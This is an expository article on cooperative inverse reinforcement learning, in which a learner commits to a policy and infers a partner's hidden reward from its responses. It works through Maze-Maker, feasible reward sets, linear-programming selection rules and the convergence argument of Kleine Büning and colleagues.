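# Inferring a partner's hidden reward during cooperative play

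## The game, the hidden reward and the order of play

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. Usually, the inferring system only watches someone perform a task and looks for a reward function, a numerical score attached to situations, that would account for the behaviour. In the cooperative form, the system also takes part in the task. Two players act in the same environment and share one reward, the joint reward, but only one of them knows it. The player who does not know it, the learner, announces how it will play. The other player, the partner, sees the announcement and plays accordingly. The learner then tries to infer the joint reward from the partner's play.

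*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) introduced this problem with a machine learner and a human partner in mind. In its opening example, the human is heading for a target in a maze, and the machine can unlock doors but does not know where the target is. Unlocking the wrong doors wastes the human's time, but the resulting detour may also show where the human wanted to go.

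### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical description of such tasks is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) give navigation as perhaps the simplest example, where the state is the agent's location and the four actions are single steps north, east, south and west. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. The reward function r gives every state a number.

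Rewards count for less the later they come. A reward t steps away is worth γ^t times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 six steps away is worth about 0.53 now. Discounting is equivalent to leaving rewards undiscounted and ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at every step.

The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that a player can expect when it starts there and follows the policy:

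V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

With finitely many states this sum has a closed form. Write V and r as columns with one entry per state, and let P be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next state under the policy. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next, which is the equation V = r + γPV. Solving it for V gives

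V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists. Each entry of Px is an average of the entries of x, so γPx is always smaller than x in its largest entry and cannot cancel it unless x is zero.

Suppose there are two cells, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and a policy that steps from A to B and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the value of B is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the value of A is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The rows of the inverse matrix, (1, 9) and (0, 10), are discounted visit counts. A player who starts at A makes one visit to A and the equivalent of nine to B. The matrix doesn't depend on the reward, so value is linear in r. For a learner given the transitions and both players' policies, r is the only unknown in the formula.

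The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the value of taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. In the two-cell example, the Q-value at A is 9 for stepping to B immediately and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for waiting one step first. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Agarwal and colleagues prove that at least one such policy always exists. It need not randomise, and in each state it takes an action with the highest Q-value.

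### What a spectator can infer

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards, from the policy to the reward. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this inference needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent's reward determines its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed optimal behaviour and characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large and always includes the reward that gives every state the same number, since every policy is equally good under that reward. Ng and Russell therefore added heuristics to pick a reward that distinguishes the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

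Watching the partner for longer does not remove the ambiguity if the environment stays the same. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) illustrates this with a maze that contains three goal squares, where the expert walks to the nearest one. Seeing that walk repeatedly gives no evidence about where the other two goals are, but if the walls were changed to bring another goal closer, the expert's next walk would reveal it. In a similar demonstration in the earlier cooperative paper, the partner walks to a reward in the top right corner in three different mazes. A standard inference method produced a different reward map from each walk, although the reward had not moved.

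### The order of play

The cooperative game has one set of states and a separate set of actions for each player. Its transition function P(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability of the next state s′ when the learner takes action a and the partner takes action b. Both players know this function. Only the partner knows r, and the learner never sees a reward arrive, even after the fact. Play runs in episodes, each with the same order:

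1. The learner commits to a policy π₁, the commitment.
2. The partner sees π₁ and chooses a policy π₂, the response.
3. Both policies run until the episode ends, and the learner observes the response in full or in part.

Game theorists call a game with this order a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower reacts. The leader and follower in such a game may have opposed interests, but in this one they have the same interests.

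Under full information, the learner observes all of π₂, including what the partner would have done in states that play never reached. This is a generous assumption, which Kleine Büning and colleagues defend for cases where an episode lasts long enough, or where the learner repeats one commitment until the partner's response is clear. Under partial information, the learner sees only one trajectory, the sequence of states and both players' actions from the start of the episode to its end. Trajectories in reinforcement learning textbooks normally include the reward at each step, but this one omits the rewards, so the learner has to infer them.

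The partner in this game reacts to the commitment it faces and does not try to teach, unlike the human in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In that related model, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) work out which demonstrations would best teach a robot.

### Maze-Maker

Kleine Büning and colleagues test their methods on a game called Maze-Maker. The two players jointly control a cart that starts at the centre of a 7 by 7 grid. Locked doors separate neighbouring cells. At every step the learner unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, which lock again afterwards, and the partner tries to move the cart north, east, south or west. If the door is locked, the cart stays where it is. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the cart goes to a random neighbouring cell. The grid contains three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, which vanish once the cart collects them.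 Only the partner knows where they are. The discount factor is 0.9.

A state consists of the cart's position and the list of rewards still on the board, so there are 49 × 8 = 392 states. The learner has six actions, one for each pair of the four doors. A deterministic commitment picks one pair for each state, so there are about 10³⁰⁵ such commitments. Full information reveals much more than partial information in this game, because a complete response specifies a move for all 392 states, while a single episode visits only a few of them. Each episode ends with probability 0.1 at every step and so lasts about ten steps on average.

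Because of discounting, the partner's route depends on how far away the rewards are as well as how large they are. If the cart doesn't slip, the reward of 3 in a corner six moves from the centre is worth 3 × 0.53, or about 1.6, at the start, while the reward of 2 in a cell next to the cart is worth 1.8. A partner who goes for the smaller reward first may therefore be choosing it only because it is closer.

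In Maze-Maker, the state records which rewards remain, so the transition function specifies the cells where rewards vanish. The formal setting assumes that the learner knows this function. Taken literally, that assumption would let the learner read the three reward locations off the transitions, so it would have to infer only which location holds which value. Kleine Büning and colleagues do not discuss this, and their algorithms do not use the shortcut but search over rewards for all 392 states.

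### A commitment as an environment

Once the learner has committed, the partner faces a problem for one player. The learner's behaviour has become part of the scenery. The partner can average over it and obtain the transitions that its own actions will produce:

P_π₁(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π₁(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

The one-player decision process with these transitions is called the induced environment. The commitment affects only its transitions, not its states, the partner's actions, the reward or the discount factor.

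In Maze-Maker, the induced environment is a floor plan. If the learner commits to unlocking the north and east doors whenever the cart is in the centre cell, then for the partner that cell has walls to the south and west. If the learner instead tosses a fair coin there to choose between unlocking north and east or north and south, the north door is always open and the east door is open half the time. An attempt to go east then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, again ignoring slips. The floor plan can also change during an episode, since the learner may commit to different doors once the cart has collected a reward.

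The method relies on the fact that a response to π₁ is a demonstration by a single agent in the environment that π₁ induces, so ordinary inverse reinforcement learning applies to every episode. Here, though, the learner chooses the environment and can choose another one in the next episode. In the maze with three goals, a spectator cannot find out where the partner would go if the nearest goal were farther away, but a learner who controls the doors can lengthen the route to that goal and see where the partner goes. Each response rules out some rewards, and the feasible set contains those that remain.

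How far this helps depends on how much the learner's actions affect the transitions. Kleine Büning and colleagues describe the two extremes. If the learner's actions have no effect, every commitment induces the same environment and the learner is in the same position as a spectator. If the partner's actions have no effect, its choices carry no information about the reward. Maze-Maker lies in between. The learner can redraw the plan at every cell, but it must open exactly two doors and can't change the chance that the cart slips.

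### Two models of the partner

What a response reveals about the reward depends on how the partner chooses it. Q∗_π₁(s, b) is the value of taking action b in state s of the induced environment and playing optimally afterwards. An optimal partner always takes an action with the highest Q∗_π₁, so a single observed action rules out every reward under which another action would have been strictly better.

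A Boltzmann-rational partner makes mistakes, but makes expensive ones less often. It takes action b with probability

π₂(b | s, π₁) = exp(β Q∗_π₁(s, b)) / Σ_b′ exp(β Q∗_π₁(s, b′)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the partner's actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The constant β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the partner chooses well. At β = 0 it picks actions uniformly at random, and as β grows without limit its play approaches optimal play. The odds of one action against another are exp(β × the difference between their Q-values). In the two-cell example the difference between stepping to B and waiting is 0.9, so the partner steps at once with probability 0.71 if β = 1 and with probability 0.9999 if β = 10. Even at β = 10, a difference of only 0.1 leaves odds of less than three to one. The Q-values in the formula also assume flawless play from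 the next step on, so this partner plans as if its present choice were the last one it could get wrong.

Economists and cognitive scientists have long used the formula to model human choice, but it is still a convenient simplification. Most algorithms in the field rely on one of three simple behavioural models, two of which are optimality and Boltzmann rationality. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes all three as amounting to noisy optimality. Skalse notes that human data differ observably from data that researchers generate from such assumptions. A guarantee for either kind of partner therefore applies to people only to the extent that they behave like the model.

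### Regret

The learner's aim is to cooperate well, and inferring the reward is a means to that end. The measure of success is regret, the value lost in an episode compared with the best commitment the learner could have made. Let π₂(π₁) be the partner's response to π₁, and average over the starting states of the game. The best achievable value is

V∗ = max over π₁ of E[ V(s₀) under π₁ and π₂(π₁) ],

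and the regret of a particular commitment is V∗ minus the same expectation for that commitment. Regret over many episodes is the sum of the regrets of the single episodes.

This benchmark is based on how the partner actually plays. If the partner makes mistakes, V∗ may be lower than what two flawless players would achieve, and the learner's regret does not include that shortfall. The learner cannot compute its own regret, because the calculation requires the reward it is trying to infer. In experiments, the researchers compute it, since they chose the reward.

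Every episode counts, so the learner has no separate practice phase in which to experiment. A query is a commitment considered for what the partner's response would reveal, but it is also the learner's contribution to that episode's play. If a rearrangement of doors in Maze-Maker delays the reward of 2 from the first step to the third, its discounted value falls from 1.8 to about 1.46. The learner makes up that loss only if seeing the partner's detour leads it to make better commitments later.

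## Writing a response as constraints on the reward

From every state of the induced environment, an optimal partner's response is at least as good as any alternative available to the partner. Under full information, where the reward r is the only unknown, this condition is a set of linear inequalities in r.

Fix the commitment. Let P_response be the matrix of next-state probabilities when the partner follows its response, and let P_b be the same matrix when the partner takes action b in every state. The value of the response satisfies V = r + γP_response V. A partner who takes b once and then returns to its response gets r + γP_b V instead. The reward of the present state appears in both expressions, because r depends on the state and not on the action, so it drops out of the comparison. For γ > 0, the deviation brings no gain if P_response V ≥ P_b V in every state. Substituting V = (I −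 γP_response)⁻¹ r gives

(P_response − P_b)(I − γP_response)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every partner action b.

This condition covers only single deviations, but it guarantees that no other policy gives the partner a higher value. In each state, any other policy, with matrix P′, picks one of the actions b or mixes several of them. So if no single deviation increases the partner's value, then V ≥ r + γP′V, or (I − γP′)V ≥ r. The entries of (I − γP′)⁻¹ are discounted visit counts, which are never negative, so multiplying both sides by this inverse preserves the inequality. This gives V ≥ (I − γP′)⁻¹ r, where the right-hand side is the value of the other policy.

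In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell derived the condition for one agent in one environment. Kleine Büning and colleagues extend it to two players by using the transitions of the induced environment, and the proof is otherwise the same.

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. The inverse matrix times r gives the value of every state under the response. The difference P_response − P_b shows how the chances of each next state change when the partner follows its response instead of taking b. The product of the two matrices has one row per state, and each row lists how many discounted visits to every state the partner gains or gives up by not taking b there. A reward is feasible if the visits gained are always worth at least as much as the visits given up.

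There is one inequality for each state and partner action, which makes 392 × 4 = 1,568 per episode in Maze-Maker. If the partner's response is deterministic, one inequality in each state compares the chosen action with itself and reduces to 0 ≥ 0, which leaves 1,176 non-trivial inequalities. A partner who randomises between two actions gives the learner more information. An optimal partner does this only if the actions are equally good, so the inequalities for both must hold with equality.

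The matrices change from one commitment to the next but the reward doesn't, so the learner adds each episode's inequalities to a single list. The feasible set consists of the rewards that satisfy the whole list. It can shrink but never grow, and it always contains the true reward as long as the partner is optimal. It is also convex, so if two rewards fit all the responses, any weighted average of them does too.

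A learner who has seen only one trajectory must consider every complete response consistent with it. Each of these responses has its own set of feasible rewards, and the rewards compatible with the trajectory form the union of these sets. The union is not always convex, so a single list of linear inequalities may not describe it.

### The three-room game

A much smaller game than Maze-Maker shows the whole calculation. The players start in a hall with doors to three rooms, A, B and C. The learner opens two of the doors. The partner then goes through either the first or the second open door in alphabetical order. Nobody leaves a room after entering it. Room A gives a reward of a at every step, room B gives b and room C gives c, with γ = 0.9.

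Suppose the learner opens A and B, and the partner picks A. With the states in the order hall, A, B, C, the matrices are

```
P_response           P_second             (I − 0.9 P_response)⁻¹

0  1  0  0           0  0  1  0           1   9   0   0
0  1  0  0           0  1  0  0           0  10   0   0
0  0  1  0           0  0  1  0           0   0  10   0
0  0  0  1           0  0  0  1           0   0   0  10
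```

P_second describes the partner's other action, going through the second open door. The first two matrices differ only in the row for the hall, where the difference is (0, 1, −1, 0). Multiplying this row by the inverse gives (0, 10, −10, 0), and the other three rows of the product are zero. The response therefore yields a single constraint with any content:

10a − 10b ≥ 0.

Each ten is the discounted number of steps that a player spends in a room, counted from the moment of entering it. From the hall, the rooms are still one step away, so the advantage of A is 9a − 9b. The hall's reward has a coefficient of zero for every pair of doors, because every route leaves the hall after one step. No response can reveal that reward, and no decision depends on it, so the rest of the example uses only a, b and c.

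### Rewards that no response can separate

If every state has the same reward κ, every state has the value κ/(1 − γ). Each row of P_response and of P_b sums to one, so both matrices leave a constant vector unchanged, and their difference maps it to zero. Every inequality then becomes 0 ≥ 0. A constant reward is therefore consistent with any response to any commitment, so no number of episodes can rule it out.

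The same calculation shows why the learner cannot tell equivalent rewards apart. Replacing r by λr + κ, with λ > 0, multiplies the left-hand side of every inequality by λ, and κ cancels, so the signs stay the same. Room rewards of (3, 1, 2), (30, 10, 20) or (8, 6, 7) would produce the same choices whichever doors the learner opened. This ambiguity is harmless because equivalent rewards also have the same optimal joint play.

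Adding a constant to the reward leaves the partner's behaviour unchanged only because the partner cannot influence how long an episode lasts. The episode ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the players do. If the partner could end the episode early, a higher reward in every state would give it a reason to continue, and its behaviour would change.

Kleine Büning and colleagues also allow λ = 0, so their definition counts constant rewards as equivalents of every reward. Constant rewards are always feasible, but they don't induce the same play, since every policy is optimal under a constant reward. At best, responses narrow the feasible set to the constant rewards and the equivalents of the true reward.

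### Non-negative rewards that sum to one

The learner can choose the reward's unit and zero point, so Kleine Büning and colleagues search only among rewards that are non-negative and sum to one. Any non-constant reward can be converted to an equivalent one of this kind by subtracting its smallest entry from all entries and dividing by the new total. For example, (3, 1, 2) becomes (2, 0, 1) and then (2/3, 0, 1/3). All constant rewards are represented by the uniform vector, which is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for three rooms.

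For the three-room game, the candidates form a triangle. At each corner, one room has all the reward, and the uniform vector is at the centre. The boundary a = b runs from the corner where C has all the reward, through the centre, to the middle of the opposite side. Swapping a and b maps the triangle onto itself, so the constraint a ≥ b removes exactly half of the candidates. The feasible set is then the triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

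The normalisation leaves one redundancy. A reward's unit and zero point are both arbitrary, but fixing the sum removes only one of these degrees of freedom, and requiring non-negative entries only limits the other. Mixing a reward with the uniform vector multiplies it by a positive number and adds a constant, so the mixture still sums to one and describes the same preferences. For example, mixing (2/3, 0, 1/3) equally with the uniform vector gives (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). In the triangle, equivalent rewards form a line from just outside the centre to the edge.

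The distance between normalised rewards is therefore a poor guide to whether they agree. The reward (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) is equivalent to (0, 0, 1), although the two are far apart. It is close to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), but under that reward the partner would choose A over C instead of C over A.

Kleine Büning and colleagues accept the redundancy. A learner could remove it by also requiring the smallest entry to be zero, but only the outline of the triangle would then remain, which is not convex. The learner would have to run a separate search for each state, treating that state as the one with the lowest reward. In Maze-Maker, that means 392 searches instead of one.

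### Picking one reward

To plan its next commitment, the learner usually picks a single reward from the feasible set. The choice matters because the next commitment may induce an environment in which two rewards that both fit the partner's behaviour so far imply different actions. Skalse proves more generally that, for a wide class of behavioural models, a reward inferred under one transition function may have the wrong optimal policies under another, even if the two functions are nearly the same. In the three-room game, the rewards (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both fit a partner who picks A over B, but they imply different choices when the learner opens A and C.

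Different selection rules give very different answers after that one response:

| Rule | Selected reward (a, b, c) |
|---|---|
| Random linear objective | (1, 0, 0) in 1/3 of draws; (½, ½, 0) in 1/4; (0, 0, 1) in 5/12 |
| Maximum margin | (1, 0, 0) |
| Centre of gravity | (0.50, 0.17, 0.33) |
| Centre of the largest circle that fits inside | (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) |

Kleine Büning and colleagues use a random linear objective. They draw a vector c with one random entry per state and look for the reward that solves

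maximise c·r, subject to r ≥ 0, the entries of r summing to one, and all the inequalities collected so far.

This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which fast standard methods exist. An optimum always lies at a corner of the feasible set, unless several corners tie. (The frequencies in the table hold if the entries of c are independent draws from one symmetric distribution.)

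The random rule requires no view about which feasible rewards are more plausible, but its guess is extreme and changes from draw to draw. In five draws out of twelve, the learner would plan as if only room C gave any reward, although it has no evidence about C. This is a poor estimate, but it sends the learner to places it knows little about. Kleine Büning and colleagues report that randomising the objective improved exploration in their experiments.

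The uniform vector also satisfies every constraint, and if the program returns it, they draw a new c. They call this unlikely, but it becomes more likely as the learner makes progress, because of the redundancy in the normalisation. Once the partner's choices have established that a ≥ b ≥ c, the uniform vector is a corner of the feasible set, and a third of all draws select it. If only rewards equivalent to the true one remain, the feasible set is a line segment with the uniform vector at one end, and half of all draws select it. The drawback is mostly the extra computing time, and each new draw takes little.

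Maximum margin, the older rule, is the heuristic Ng and Russell used to single out one reward. It adds up the gaps between the partner's chosen action and the next best one in each state, and selects the feasible reward with the largest total. This too is a linear program, with one additional variable per state and episode for the smallest gap. Mixing a reward with the uniform vector shrinks all its gaps, so the rule picks the outer end of each line of equivalent rewards and never selects the uniform vector if a reward with a positive total exists.

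A learner who uses maximum margin in effect assumes that the partner had the strongest possible reason for what it did. In the three-room game, the total gap is 10a − 10b, which is largest when A gets all the reward. B gets none because the partner turned it down, and C gets none even though the partner never had the chance to choose it.

The published experiments don't show which of the two rules is better. Kleine Büning and colleagues ran maximum margin only as a baseline that used the response to the first commitment, while the random rule used the responses to all commitments. The random rule's lower regret is mainly due to the additional environments. Comparing the rules themselves would require applying both to the same feasible set.

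A central point of the feasible set is the most cautious choice. One such point is the centre of gravity, the equally weighted average of all feasible rewards. The value of a fixed pair of policies is linear in the reward, so its value under the centre of gravity equals its average value over the feasible set. This is a good reason to plan with the centre of gravity, although the partner's policy is not fixed, because the partner knows the reward and will adapt its policy to it.

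Giving every point equal weight is an assumption. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over rewards. The centre of gravity is the mean of this distribution if the prior is uniform over normalised rewards and the partner is optimal. But a uniform prior over the triangle is not uniform over preferences. The centre is twice as far from a corner as from the middle of a side, so the prior gives about four times as much weight to preferences in which one room stands out as the best as to those in which one stands out as the worst. With more states, the imbalance is much larger.

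The centre of gravity also takes a lot of computation. In Maze-Maker the learner would have to average over a region with 391 dimensions, which in practice means estimating the average by random sampling. Finding the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the feasible set requires only a linear program. However, this centre can't be interpreted as an average, and the two centres can imply different preferences. In the example, C ranks above B under the centre of gravity but equal to B under the centre of the largest circle.

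### Estimating the whole feasible set

Researchers have proposed many other criteria for selecting a reward, including maximum entropy. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) belongs to a line of work that postpones the selection and estimates the entire set of feasible rewards. Metelli and colleagues trace the idea back to Ng and Russell, whose inequalities describe the set implicitly, since one can use them to check whether a given reward belongs to it. The newer work adds an explicit description that generates the members directly.

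Metelli and others published that description in 2021 for rewards that depend on the action as well as the state, and Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, restate it. With the partner's actions and the transitions of the induced environment, it reads

r(s, b) = V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P_π₁(s′ | s, b) V(s′) − ζ(s, b).

The formula gives a reward under which the response is optimal for any state values V(s) and any penalties ζ(s, b) ≥ 0, provided the penalty is zero for every action b that the partner takes in state s. Every such reward arises from some choice of V and ζ. The penalty is the loss from taking b once in s and then returning to the response.

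The formula also shows how much the learner gains by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. If actions could have rewards of their own, the partner's choice of A over B would not show that room A has a higher reward than room B, since the partner might enjoy walking through door A. With a state-only reward, r(s, b) must be the same for every b, which fixes the penalties at ζ(s, b) = γ[(P_response − P_b)V](s). Requiring the penalties to be non-negative then gives the inequality of Ng and Russell again.

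That gain comes with a loss of stability. Metelli and colleagues define the distance between two feasible sets as the largest distance from any reward in one set to the nearest reward in the other. They study tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards between −1 and 1. Small errors in the transitions lead to small errors in the feasible set when the reward may depend on the state, the action and the step, but not always when it may depend only on the state and the step.

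In their counterexample, the expert's action leads to one state with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to another, while an estimate puts that probability slightly below one half. Under the estimate, the expert's choice implies the opposite ranking of the two states, so the two sets of feasible rewards are at least 1 apart however small the error is. If the expert's action must also beat all others by a minimum margin, a small error can leave no feasible reward at all.

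The cooperative game has state-only rewards, so it would be open to the same instability if it did not assume that both players know the transition function exactly. In an application where the learner had to estimate how often a cart slips, for example, it could draw the wrong conclusion when the partner chose between actions of nearly equal value.

A fixed set of recorded behaviour may also not be enough to learn the feasible set. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves this by showing that two environments can fit the same records but have different feasible sets. Even with good data, a learner that needs a single reward to act must still choose one from the set. Metelli and colleagues leave open how guarantees for the whole set, including their bounds on the number of samples, translate into guarantees for a single selected reward.

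Later researchers have tried to make the set smaller or more useful. The inequalities from an optimal partner show only that the chosen action is at least as good as the others and don't limit how much better it is. Poiani and colleagues obtain such limits by adding suboptimal experts whose loss is known to stay within some bound ξ. Suppose a second partner in the three-room game chooses B, and the learner knows this partner never gives up more than 0.9 in value. Then 9a − 9b ≤ 0.9, so the reward for A is at most 0.1 higher than the reward for B. An additional expert helps only if it behaves differently from the optimal one, and the learner has to know ξ in advance.

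*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces the optimal expert with several suboptimal ones. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) is more critical of the feasible set as a goal and measures how well a reward fits the behaviour, instead of asking only whether it belongs to the set. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again seeks a single reward, but one that works across a family of transition functions. The observer chooses the transitions under which the expert acts, much as the learner does through its commitments, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

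When several players each have their own reward, the feasible set can become too large to be of much use. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies players in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own policy. In its example, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both choose stag, an observer learns only that neither would have gained by switching to hare alone. The rewards for both choosing hare remain unconstrained, as does each hunter's reward for choosing stag alone. Some feasible rewards make stag the best choice whatever the other hunter does, and others create new equilibria in which the hunters choose differently. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore assume that players value some randomness in their own play, which makes the equilibrium unique.

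The learner in the cooperative game doesn't need to know which of several equilibria it is observing, because all optimal responses in the induced environment have the same value. If the two hunters shared one reward and the learner committed to stag, the partner's choice would still provide no information about the outcomes in which the learner hunts hare. But the learner could commit to hare in the next episode, and the partner would then have to choose between those outcomes.

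## The linear-programming loop and when it converges

An inferred reward helps the learner only if it leads to a better commitment in the next episode. Kleine Büning and colleagues connect the two in a loop, their Algorithm 1, for a learner who faces an optimal partner and observes complete responses. The learner starts with a first commitment, which the researchers choose at random in their experiments, and then repeats six steps:

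1. It commits to its current policy.
2. It observes the partner's complete response.
3. It converts the response into linear inequalities and adds them to the list from earlier episodes.
4. It draws a random objective, with one number per state.
5. It solves the linear program for that objective, which gives a feasible reward, the guess. If the guess is the constant reward, it goes back to step 4.
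6. It computes an optimal joint policy for the guess and keeps its own half as the next commitment.

In step 6 the learner assumes the guess is correct and plans as if it controlled both players. Maze-Maker has 24 joint actions in each state, and standard methods solve such a problem in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. The learner can discard the partner's half of the plan, because an optimal partner will respond at least as well without it.

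In Maze-Maker, the list of constraints can exceed 35,000 inequalities after 30 episodes. Kleine Büning and colleagues solved the linear program with the Python library SciPy on a virtual machine with 32 processors.

The learner always plays the commitment that looks best under its current guess. It never chooses a commitment to learn from the response, so it explores only because the guess changes from one episode to the next.

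### Three episodes in the three-room game

Suppose the true rewards of rooms A, B and C are (3, 1, 2) and the learner first opens A and B. The partner enters A, the best room, so the episode has no regret. The learner records the constraint a ≥ b. With probability 1/4, the linear program now returns the guess (½, ½, 0). Under this guess, A and B are equally good, and every pair of doors includes at least one of them, so every pair is an optimal commitment. If the learner opens B and C, it expects the partner to enter B, but the partner enters C. The players lose 9 × (3 − 2) = 9 compared with opening A, and the new constraint c ≥ b rules out the guess.

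The feasible set now has the corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and the constant reward. Once the learner has discarded any constant guesses, the other two corners are equally likely. Suppose it draws (0, 0, 1) and opens A and C. The partner enters A, and the constraint a ≥ c rules out this guess too. This time the wrong guess did not reduce the reward, because one of the doors it led the learner to open happened to be the door to the best room. The learner now knows that A is the best room and B the worst. No response to a fixed pair of doors could narrow the feasible set further.

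### Proposition 1 and its two assumptions

Proposition 1 in the paper states that, under two assumptions, the loop's average regret per episode tends to zero with probability one.

The first assumption applies to any non-constant reward r and any joint policy (π₁, π₂) that is optimal under r but suboptimal under the true reward. It requires that at least one response to the commitment π₁ that is optimal under the true reward be suboptimal under r. This can be called the exposure condition, because the partner can expose r as wrong by playing such a response.

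The second assumption is that the partner responds optimally and chooses uniformly at random between equally good policies. Suppose the true rewards are (1, 0, 0), the guess is (0, 0, 1), and the learner opens B and C. The partner is indifferent between the two rooms. If it always chose C in such ties, the learner would see the response it expected and have no reason to drop the guess. A partner that chooses at random enters B half the time, and the learner can rule out the guess when it sees this happen.

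### Counting the errors

The proposition follows from a counting argument. Each deterministic commitment divides the normalised rewards into groups, with two rewards in the same group if exactly the same responses are optimal under both. The number of groups is finite because there are finitely many deterministic responses. For example, the commitment to open A and B divides the triangle of room rewards into three groups: a > b, a < b and a = b.

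Suppose the learner plays a commitment that is optimal under its guess, and the partner exposes an error in the guess by responding in a way that is suboptimal under it. The response is then suboptimal under every other reward in the same group, so the new inequalities rule out the whole group. The learner never drops a constraint, so if it returns to this commitment later, its guess must come from a different group. Each exposed error therefore involves a different combination of commitment and group, and if there are N combinations, the partner can expose at most N errors.

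Some suboptimal episodes may not expose the error. But under the exposure condition, whenever a guess leads to a suboptimal commitment, at least one of the partner's optimal responses contradicts the guess. Since the partner breaks ties at random, it chooses a contradicting response with at least some fixed probability p. The expected number of suboptimal episodes after the first is then at most N/p. Each episode can lose at most the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, divided by 1 − γ. Total regret is therefore finite with probability one, so the average regret per episode tends to zero as the number of episodes grows.

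The argument works for any rule that selects a non-constant feasible reward, so the random objective is not essential. The constant reward must be excluded because no response could rule it out, and the learner could keep playing arbitrary commitments. The argument shows that the learner eventually stops making commitments that lose reward, but not that it identifies the true reward.

The argument gives no useful convergence rate. Maze-Maker has about 10³⁰⁵ deterministic commitments. The optimal actions in a state can be any of the 15 non-empty subsets of the four directions, so each commitment may have up to 15³⁹², or about 10⁴⁶¹, groups. In the worst case, the partner is indifferent everywhere and only one of its 4³⁹² responses contradicts the guess, so the argument guarantees only that p is at least about 10⁻²³⁶. The resulting upper bound on the expected number of suboptimal episodes is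 about 10¹⁰⁰². Kleine Büning and colleagues leave regret bounds for particular games as an open question, but expect them to depend on how much the learner can affect the transitions.

### The published proof

Kleine Büning and colleagues use the same groups but measure their volume instead of counting them. They argue that all but finitely many groups have a volume greater than some constant ε. Each exposed error would then shrink the feasible set by at least ε, which cannot happen indefinitely.

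This step has a gap. A group may have volume ε in the space of all normalised rewards, but earlier responses may already have ruled out much of it, so the new response removes only what is left. For example, in the second episode of the three-room game, the guess (½, ½, 0) belonged to the group b > c, which covers half of the triangle. The first episode had already removed the half with a < b, so subtracting another half would leave nothing. But only the rewards with a ≥ b > c were still feasible in that group. They make up a sixth of the triangle, so a third remained.

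The gap is repairable. With finitely many deterministic commitments and responses, the feasible set can take only finitely many shapes, so the removed pieces can have only finitely many volumes. The smallest positive volume can serve as ε. This choice does not handle pieces with zero volume, which arise when a guess makes two actions exactly equal. Such guesses are common in this loop because the linear program returns corners of the feasible set, where several constraints hold with equality.

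The published proof sets these cases aside as finitely many exceptions. But there are only finitely many groups, so the exceptions could include all of them. The exceptions are harmless only because the learner can lose each group at most once. This is the counting argument, which proves the proposition without using volumes.

### Two doors

Without the exposure condition, the learner can keep losing value forever, even in a tiny game. Suppose a hall leads to two rooms, L and R. The learner knows that one room gives a reward of 1 on entry and the other gives nothing, but only the partner knows which is which. The learner can open the left door, the right door or both. If it opens one door, the players go through it whatever the partner does. If it opens both, the partner chooses the room, but reaching it takes one extra step through a passage. With γ = 0.9 and discounting counted from the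 earliest possible entry, the rewarding room is worth 1 through a single open door and 0.9 when both doors are open.

If the learner guesses that L is rewarded, its best commitment is to open only the left door, since a reward of 1 is more than 0.9. If it guesses R, it opens only the right door. Either way, the partner cannot affect the outcome, so every response is optimal under both rewards. Every inequality then reduces to 0 ≥ 0, and both rewards remain feasible. The next random objective is again equally likely to select either one, so the learner opens the wrong door in half of all episodes. It loses an average of 0.5 per episode, or about 50 over 100 episodes, and never improves.

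Opening both doors once would carry a penalty of 0.1, but the learner would see which room the partner chose and could open the right door from then on. The loop never selects this option, because opening both doors is not an optimal commitment under either reward or any mixture of the two.

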